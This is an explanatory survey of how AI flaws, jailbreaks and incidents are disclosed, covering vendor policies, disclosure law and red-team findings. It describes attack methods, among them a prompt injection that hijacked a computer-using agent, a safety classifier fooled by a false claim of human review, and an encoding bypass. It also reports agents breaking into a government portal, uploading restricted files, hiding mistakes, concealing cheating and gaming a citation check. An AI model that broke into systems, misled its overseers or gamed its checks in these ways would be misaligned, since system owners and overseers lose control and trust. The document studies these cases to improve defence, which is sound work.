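The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated purpose and limits. If an auditor certifies a model as unbiased and somebody later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined, that bias would not count as a vulnerability because nobody has attacked anything. The people affected still need to know, and the developer needs a chance to correct it.

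A single mistake is usually not a flaw, because users expect a model to make some. A report that one junk email got past a spam filter is of little use to the vendor, but a simple method for getting any junk email past it is worth reporting. Between these extremes, a report needs statistics to show that the model makes more errors than expected. If a vendor says its assistant misfiles 2% of messages and a customer sees it misfile five in 100, the excess could be bad luck, since a result that high would occur about 5% of the time. Fifty in 1,000 would be hard to explain as bad luck. Some errors are serious enough that a single one counts as a flaw, and Cattell and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge this case by case.

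Their framework, coordinated flaw disclosure, has four main parts:

- a longer model card (the document that describes a model's intended uses), with the purpose and limits spelled out;
- a way to add common uses that the developer did not foresee;
- an independent panel to settle disputes;
- an automated check that tries to reproduce each reported problem.

The second and third parts matter because, if a flaw is whatever falls outside the developer's own description, a developer could write a vague description and reject most reports. Even with a panel, the line between a flaw and intended behaviour would often be unclear. The framework was a proposal whose pilot had not yet taken place, so it offers no evidence yet that developers would accept a panel's rulings.

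### The British principles for safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute examined the narrower problem of how to receive reports of safeguard bypasses. They started from the NCSC's existing advice on software flaws and drew on the institute's experience of judging a public contest in attacking agents. They distinguished bounty programmes, which pay for reports, from disclosure programmes.

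Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the main condition for opening a safeguard bypass disclosure programme is that the developer already has mature security management and a working process for responsible disclosure. Otherwise, it may mishandle the bypasses it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists principles for running the programme. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them.

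Reproducing a flaw in a model takes more care than reproducing one in most software. A screenshot of one bad answer shows only that the model gave it once. The report should include the full conversation, the model version if the user can see it, and how many attempts failed before one worked, so that the vendor can measure how often the bypass works.

The two bodies warn that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also leave open how companies should handle an attack that works on several of their models, and how to rate the severity of a bypass when the developer doesn't know where customers use the model. The same jailbreak might be harmless in a homework helper but dangerous in an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system.

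### What AI vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh, provides the most systematic evidence on existing programmes. The researchers took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, to avoid counting companies that only put "AI" in their marketing. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bounty platforms, in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, through web searches and on the company's own site.

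Of the companies sampled, 96 (36%) had no discoverable reporting channel, and about three quarters of those published no security information. Across the whole sample, 40% ran a bug bounty and about 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Most of the others with a channel offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 8% of companies that build the models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Those platforms may be harder for attackers to reach because they are less often open to the internet.

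Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. That doesn't mean the other 82% would refuse a report about their model, since some might accept it under their general rules, but a researcher couldn't know beforehand. Where policies did address AI, they treated different problems very differently:

| Problem | How often policies accept it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of conventional security aims | 90% |
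| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Manipulated inputs | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

A report of the hidden instruction in the email would therefore have a fair chance of acceptance, unlike a report of a jailbreak. Vendors seem most comfortable with problems like those their security teams already handle. This leaves a gap, because Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 1,130 recorded AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved unsafe content.

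Similarly, 67% of the policies that mention AI promise researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the rest. Someone who reports a prompt injection in a product may be taking a legal risk if the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI.

The study measured what companies had published, and a company with a good policy may still leave reports unread. Two people independently coded the same 100 passages and largely agreed, so the study's descriptions of the policies are probably reliable.

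### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even the best-known developers handle jailbreaks badly. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

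Only OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it had fixed them. It was unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model was vulnerable to the same jailbreak. The developers also graded severity themselves, using criteria that participants couldn't see, and a developer that advertises how well its safeguards held up has a reason to understate severity.

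Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gave an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a bad sign that such a serious report got no further response.

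Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It points users to the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments partly support this, though not against attackers who adapt. Even if a fix is slow, that is hardly a reason to refuse the report. Google's buttons let users flag a bad answer but give them no space to explain the method that produced it.

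The case for secrecy is stronger. A working jailbreak for weapons advice shouldn't be public before the developer has fixed it, and it can be hard to tell when a language model has been fixed. If the fix blocks little more than the known wording, a detailed description could still help attackers months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. That seems a reasonable trade, since it reveals very little that an attacker could use.

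Anthropic has partly opened up its reporting of jailbreaks. After a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, the company opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other vendors. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the danger, decides how open a developer is. However, this is one case, and advice on weapons may be riskier to discuss in public than cyber jailbreaks.

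They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them. Legal scholars have raised the same concern, but there is no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular failure to respond.

#### Sharing between developers

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would collect reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes took. Parts of it exist already. FLARE-AI, a free tool released by researchers from several US universities in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's coordination process, though developers don't have to respond. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that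 lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### When government testers find the flaw

Government testers can get a developer's attention more easily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. The testers found two conventional software flaws but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged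 in.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix was probably faster because OpenAI hosts the product itself and because part of the attack used flaws in ordinary software, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements, but not that the fix took one day.

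Flaws in the safeguards themselves took longer to fix. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The two organisations met roughly every week, and OpenAI repeatedly changed the safeguards, which the testers then attacked again. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many alerts, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing it.

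Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows the same difference between a patch and a redesign. Testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming in the text that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded the whole exchange so that the classifier missed it, and the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one encoding. The document doesn't report how long either fix took.

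These testers had help that no outside researcher gets. OpenAI gave the British team versions of its models without some safeguards, let it read the reasoning of its safety monitor, and switched off the system that bans accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* attributes the results to this access. But the arrangement is voluntary, and both companies chose what to publish about it.

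### Public records of incidents

Two public collections record past AI incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, researchers and users, and editors review each one. Its *Incident 807* concerns a child protection worker in Australia who reportedly used ChatGPT to draft a court report that contained errors and played down the risks to a child. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose entries carry AI-generated summaries. The monitor includes events as ordinary as a ChatGPT outage (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026).

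Researchers can use these collections to see which harms recur, as Piao and colleagues did. They are much less useful to someone on call. A CVE entry lists the versions a company needs to replace, but an entry about a bad court report gives another agency only a reason for caution, with nothing to search for in its systems. The collections also include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so they will miss most of what companies find internally.

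### What the law requires

Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to a government body. These are the main duties in the European Union, California and New York:

| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
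| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models | Providers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for the first report; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | January 1, 2026 |
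| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The code of practice is voluntary, and sets specific time limits for the Act's "without undue delay" for the companies that sign it. The dates for high-risk systems are later than in the original Act because the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

California's definition of a reportable incident covers stolen model weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most of the incidents in this field, including the forwarded invoices, would not qualify. The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, however long ago it happened. The reports go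 to the authorities, and none of these provisions requires a developer to warn the organisation whose system its agent has entered.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system in June 2026, and the government didn't know for almost three months. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, then read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

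Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
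| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in. The company found it while searching back through billions of agent runs, and Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that the company said it learned of the breach only in August. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

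OpenAI then waited at least 29 days. Kwon said the company wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that this was a mistake and that it is better to warn people with partial information. Early reports can be wrong, and Anthropic's early account of its own incidents needed correcting later. But Services Australia could have taken the portal offline without knowing why the agent had attacked it.

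The rest of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and described a "security vulnerability". That is the right way for a researcher to report a flaw nobody has used yet, but this one had already been used, so the message needed to reach the people who handle incidents. The agency's staff treated it as a tip, spent two working days checking whether the flaw was real, and rated the impact as low. They told the AI Safety Institute only after a minister's office asked whether anyone had.

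On September 18 the minister's staff read in the news that OpenAI planned to disclose incidents within six or 12 business days, depending on how much investigation each incident needed. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the portal without mutual consent.

Probably none of the rules in the table would have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of California's definition. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer, but it's unclear whether it would cover a break-in outside Europe by an internal agent. If the deadlines had applied, counting from August 12, New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15 and California's 15 days on August 27. Notice would have come two to four weeks sooner, but the first 54 days would have been the same.

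By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search for incidents, using about 7,000 graphics processors and its own models to read around 50 petabytes of data. Few companies could afford such a search. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to search thoroughly, so a law would need to cover searching as well as reporting.

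Australia has not settled what its law will require. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the OpenAI Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that companies would have to report breaches, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government planned a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start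 date. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting, and legislation may follow in 2027.

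## Where the comparison with software security fails

Services Australia's staff handled OpenAI's message as a report of a software flaw because their procedures were for such reports. A team that borrows any procedure from software security runs a similar risk, since models differ from ordinary programs in at least six ways that affect the work.

### Intended behaviour is only partly written down

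The users and developers of a program mostly agree on what it should do. When React let strangers run code on other people's servers, for example, nobody had to debate whether this was a fault. A language model's developer can write down principles for how it should behave, but those principles can't cover everything people might ask for.

*Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". Hollander's company tests self-driving vehicles, and the problem is well known in that field. In one case, a delivery robot stopped and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing, and nobody had considered that a robot could do harm by standing still.

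OpenAI encountered a similar gap in April 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express, 2026). It had asked a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents had trouble passing files to each other, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and shared the link. If the rule was about where the agents could get their data, the agent arguably followed it, but whoever wrote the rule probably would not have approved of the upload.

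Without a clear definition of an incident, companies decide afterwards what counts as one, when they have an interest in keeping the definition narrow. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company knew but didn't disclose it. It later said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

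Software specifications also have gaps, and developers fill them as they find them. The email assistant's team can do the same by adding a rule that the assistant never sends mail outside the company during a job that only asks for a summary. A program can check that rule without judgement. Such rules work for actions but much less well for qualities such as honesty or tact, and no simple check would have caught GPT-4o's flattery. If the model broke a rule that already existed at the time of the incident, more training examples may help. If there was no such rule, someone has to write it first, or the people preparing the examples may teach the model contradictory things.

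### Retraining changes more than the fault

Developers can list the lines that a patch changes and usually work out which parts of the program depend on them. Retraining can shift every weight in a model, and nobody can tell by inspecting the weights how else the model's behavior will change.

A newer version can do worse even on behaviour that its developer tests closely. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

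Testing can't make up for the missing knowledge. Suppose the assistant's team wants to cover ten kinds of request, ten kinds of sender, ten tools and five languages. That makes 5,000 combinations. To rule out a failure rate above about 1% in each, the team needs 300 runs without a failure per combination, or 1.5 million runs in total. Those runs wouldn't measure how often the assistant fails on an eleventh kind of request.

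Tests don't prove ordinary software correct either, and React's first fix for the infinite loop was incomplete. *Security Mindset* (2022), an essay by a specialist who has professionally attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, reports that even the better development teams only sometimes had tests that ran 95% of their code, which is still far from proof. But an engineer can read a patch and reason about requests that nobody has tried, for instance because they all pass through the corrected function. If the assistant's team needs that kind of certainty, it has to make the fix in the ordinary code around the model.

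### Instructions and data arrive in one stream

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an old problem named after SQL, a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up invoices by pasting whatever a visitor types into a template: find all invoices where the customer is '…'. Instead of a name, an attacker types text that closes the quotation mark and adds "or 1 = 1". Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's invoices. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the template and the name separately so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

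*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff against relying on the resemblance between the two attacks. A database distinguishes commands from values, so developers can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give priority to its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but each method adds a distinction that the model doesn't have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

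He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that anyone who can get text into the model can use all its tools, and limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

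David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The email assistant would lose access to old invoices and its send-mail tool as soon as it opened a message from outside. The hidden instruction could still mislead the model, but the model could not retrieve or send the invoices. The drawback is that the assistant would need an employee's help to look up a supplier's invoice and answer the supplier's question.

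Prompt injection could become rare, as SQL injection did, but a complete fix may need a different kind of model. Attackers have used SQL injection since the 1990s. It peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches safer defaults made it rare. *Security Mindset* describes a client with a related flaw, which let attackers plant code in its web pages. Year after year, the client filtered out the latest attack instead of encoding the output correctly, which would have solved the problem. The paper suggests that the industry needed to see many such failures before it understood the proper fix. The comparison with prompt injection is limited because databases could already tell commands from values when developers started using parameterised queries.

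### Defences work only most of the time

A parameterised query stops the two-hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. If a prompt injection has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A defence that blocks 99% of attacks is useful against someone who tries once, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the success rate per attempt to 0.5% only reduces that chance to 63%. To keep it below 5%, defenders would have to reduce the success rate to about one in 3,900.

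Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that recognises an email as an attack will probably recognise an identical copy, so repeating the same attack may succeed less often than the formula predicts. The formula may also underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure.

Failed attempts leave traces. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends looking for failed tool calls as an early sign. Suppose the assistant's monitor detects only one failed attempt in five, but the team blocks the attacker as soon as it does. On each attempt the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19.8% chance (0.99 × 0.2) of failing and being caught. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198), or about 5%, however many attempts the attacker plans. A fast response can make up for quite a weak filter, as long as the attacker can't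 come back from another address. It doesn't help against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant, because those failures never reach the company's logs.

### Nobody can recall published weights

Attackers can practice in private most easily when a model's weights are public. They can run the model on their own computers as often as they like, without an account that someone could close. The developer can publish a safer version, but copies of the old one remain available.

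Developers can't recall copies of ordinary software either, but anyone who runs a site on React wants the patch, because the flaw puts the site at risk. A company whose assistant runs on an open model and is vulnerable to prompt injection also wants the fix. Someone who uses an open model to write malware, however, benefits from weak safeguards and will keep the old version or remove the safeguards with further training. An update therefore does little against deliberate misuse, and the checks before release matter more than they do for a model the developer hosts.

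Public weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the break-in to its systems, and they let outside researchers reproduce a flaw in a copy that doesn't change. These are good reasons to publish a model whose worst misuse would be mild, but they are weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one harmful use could outweigh many benefits.

### The system may cause the incident itself

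Security teams usually look for someone who has broken in. An agent already has credentials and permission to run commands, so it is more like an employee who misuses their access. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders cleaned up after an apparent intrusion but left the agents responsible for it in place.

The six cases OpenAI disclosed that September include models hiding mistakes from users and models leaving instructions for future versions of themselves. In one case, according to The Business Times, an unreleased model told an agent during training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. OpenAI says the cases don't indicate how often such things happen.

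Companies have long managed insider risk by giving people only the access they need, requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions, and keeping logs that insiders can't edit. OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI has also cut back standing privileges, permissions that stay active when nobody is using them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

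Some of this experience doesn't transfer to models. Fear of dismissal or prosecution keeps many employees honest, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model. A fault in a model is also present in every copy at once, whereas a dishonest employee is usually just one person.

Investigators do have one large advantage, which is that they can return a model to the moment before it misbehaved, change one piece of evidence and see what it does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can often read its reasoning too, though that may become less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (2026) repeats an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If this second-hand, anonymous claim is right, investigators should put more weight on what a model did than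 on what it wrote.

### Learning from failures requires surviving them

Security operations improve because teams notice failures and survive to fix them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that fixing problems as they appear will stop working once agents act on their own, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's error from becoming a disaster.

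The record on noticing failures is already poor. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems. Every incident so far has been survivable, but that is weak evidence that incidents involving more capable systems will be.

#### Bumpers

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but still thinks trial and error is the best plan available. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares his strategy to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer audits a model several times during training, using many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, such as the model only pretending to accept its training, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again with a changed method. Once the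 warning signs stop, the developer releases the model gradually, keeps monitoring it, and repeats the process if new signs appear.

Anthropic did much the same when a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer". But the plan works only if the loop reaches a model without warning signs after fairly few attempts, and if such a model is very likely to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend.

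Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of a misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this claim, since OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But this evidence can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

How much a clean audit means also depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the audits catch 90% of dangerous models and pass every safe one, and the developer keeps trying until a model passes:

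| Share of attempts that produce a dangerous model | Attempts needed on average | Chance that the model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |

A developer who needs five attempts should suspect that the last row applies and trust the fifth model much less than one that passed at once. The table also understates the risk, because it assumes that the audits stay equally good. Repeating the loop puts the audits under what Bowman calls selection pressure, much as training on a monitor's verdicts puts pressure on the monitor. Bowman is estimating rather than measuring, but he thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods he has in mind could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times. With only two or three methods and bad luck, he thinks a handful of repetitions could be too many.

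Using several audits helps only if they fail for different reasons. Six audits that each miss half of all dangerous models would together miss 1.6% if their misses were independent (0.5⁶). If the audits share a weakness that lets one dangerous model in ten evade all six, they will together miss at least 10%. Bowman wants researchers who know every audit to look for such weaknesses by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it through. If they succeed, the developer has found a gap, but a failed attempt is only mildly reassuring because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

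Bowman limits the plan to systems roughly as capable as human experts. He expects both assumptions to weaken for systems that reason far better than people, and he hopes that earlier, trustworthy models will have helped with the research by then. It may be hard to tell when a developer has reached that point, because a model's abilities are uneven. A model could be better than its testers at escaping from a sandbox but still worse than them at most other work.

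Bowman says he expects to "muddle through". Zvi complains in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026) that he hears a less careful version of this from some Anthropic staff, who think they will manage because they are better at operations than their competitors. Good operations would shorten the time between a warning and a response, which doesn't help if there is no warning.

#### The case for a security mindset

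*Security Mindset* starts from the principle that a system will have any failure its designers have not deliberately prevented. Its author used to make developers write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing how someone could misuse it. He thinks few non-trivial programs could go a year with a million-dollar bug bounty without a payout, and that aligning a very capable AI is several orders of magnitude harder than securing software. Software developers could also study many real breaches of each kind, whereas the first real failure of a system far more capable than people has, in his words, "a high chance of killing us".

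Critics reply that this treats the model as an enemy, and that an aligned model isn't looking for weaknesses. If one input in a million triggers a fault, 10,000 ordinary sessions a day would produce it about once every 100 days, but an attacker who knew about it could trigger it every time. On this view, developers mostly need reliability, a lower standard than security, and they face a hostile model only if alignment has already failed. Human attackers are a separate problem with separate remedies, such as protecting the weights.

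The two sides disagree mainly about whether training could produce a hostile model without anyone noticing, and today's evidence can't settle the question. But a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in its scoring without being hostile, because reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including the use of loopholes. In a test in October 2025, one of OpenAI's models had to cite public data for an answer but couldn't find any, so it uploaded its own file to a hosting service and later tried to cite it. A developer who had tested the scoring only on honest answers would have missed this loophole.

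A security mindset therefore makes sense for sandboxes, scoring programs and anything else that training puts under pressure, even for someone who expects the model to turn out well. Assuming that every model is secretly hostile goes much further, and would rule out many useful jobs that depend on trusting the model with some access.

#### Rewind, fix, check

A proposal from August 2026 is meant to make trial and error more systematic, using methods developed for testing computer chips and self-driving cars. After an incident, the developer returns to the last version of the model that behaved well, tries an improved training method, and checks the result under heavy pressure, using training and tests designed to bring the fault back. The developer repeats this until the result is good enough, then proceeds cautiously, with occasional rechecks.

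AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. The proposal adds a map of the situations that tests should cover, such as each kind of request combined with each kind of person who might make it. A failure then leads to new tests for related situations, and any situation on the map without a test counts as a known risk. In the email assistant example, the theft of the invoices would lead testers to add "instructions hidden in content" as a dimension of the map and combine it with every tool and every type of file.

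A developer who has saved enough versions of a model can find the last good one quickly. Suppose there are 64 saved versions between one known to be good and one known to be bad. Testing the middle one shows which half contains the change, and about six tests are enough to find it. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program. The method works only if the bad behaviour persists once the model has learned it, and each test needs many runs because the model may misbehave only sometimes. Retraining afterwards is usually the expensive part. The proposal includes splitting training into phases so that problems show up earlier.

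The method is weakest against a model that can tell when it is being tested. One critic argued that once a model is capable enough, all that matters is whether it thinks it is being tested, and a test can hardly cover the case where it thinks it isn't. However, models recognise tests from many cues, which developers can vary one at a time. Developers can also give a series of saved versions of a model the same task with and without signs of supervision. If deception develops gradually, an early version may behave worse when it sees no such signs. The method fails if deception appears suddenly or if even the early versions recognise the comparison as a test.

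The proposal is based on an analogy with other kinds of engineering and reports no results. It does include a useful warning that a falling count of new faults can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the testers' methods have found all they can, or the model has adapted to the tests.

#### Safety cases before training continues

Bumpers and the rewind-fix-check loop both let training begin and correct it later, whereas a safety case requires an argument first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, an idea from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

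OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

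Such a document adds to a list of tests by showing which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions. Suppose the claim is that agents in a training run can't reach the internet. The evidence would be the network's design and the results of attempts to escape, and the argument would assume that the sandbox has no unknown flaws. If somebody then finds a flaw, everyone can see which claim has lost its support. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines call for the company to have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on that claim.

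The guidelines also address the pressure to approve one's own work. A colleague writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

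All these vetoes belong to people inside the company, who share its deadlines and its interest in releasing models. Zvi would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff too. He also worries about listing risks one by one, because a list omits any risk nobody has thought of. His most practical suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. Developers could then learn from more failures without any additional harm.

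OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. There is still no agreed standard for what a safety case has to prove. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training in August, while Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common measure for judging them.

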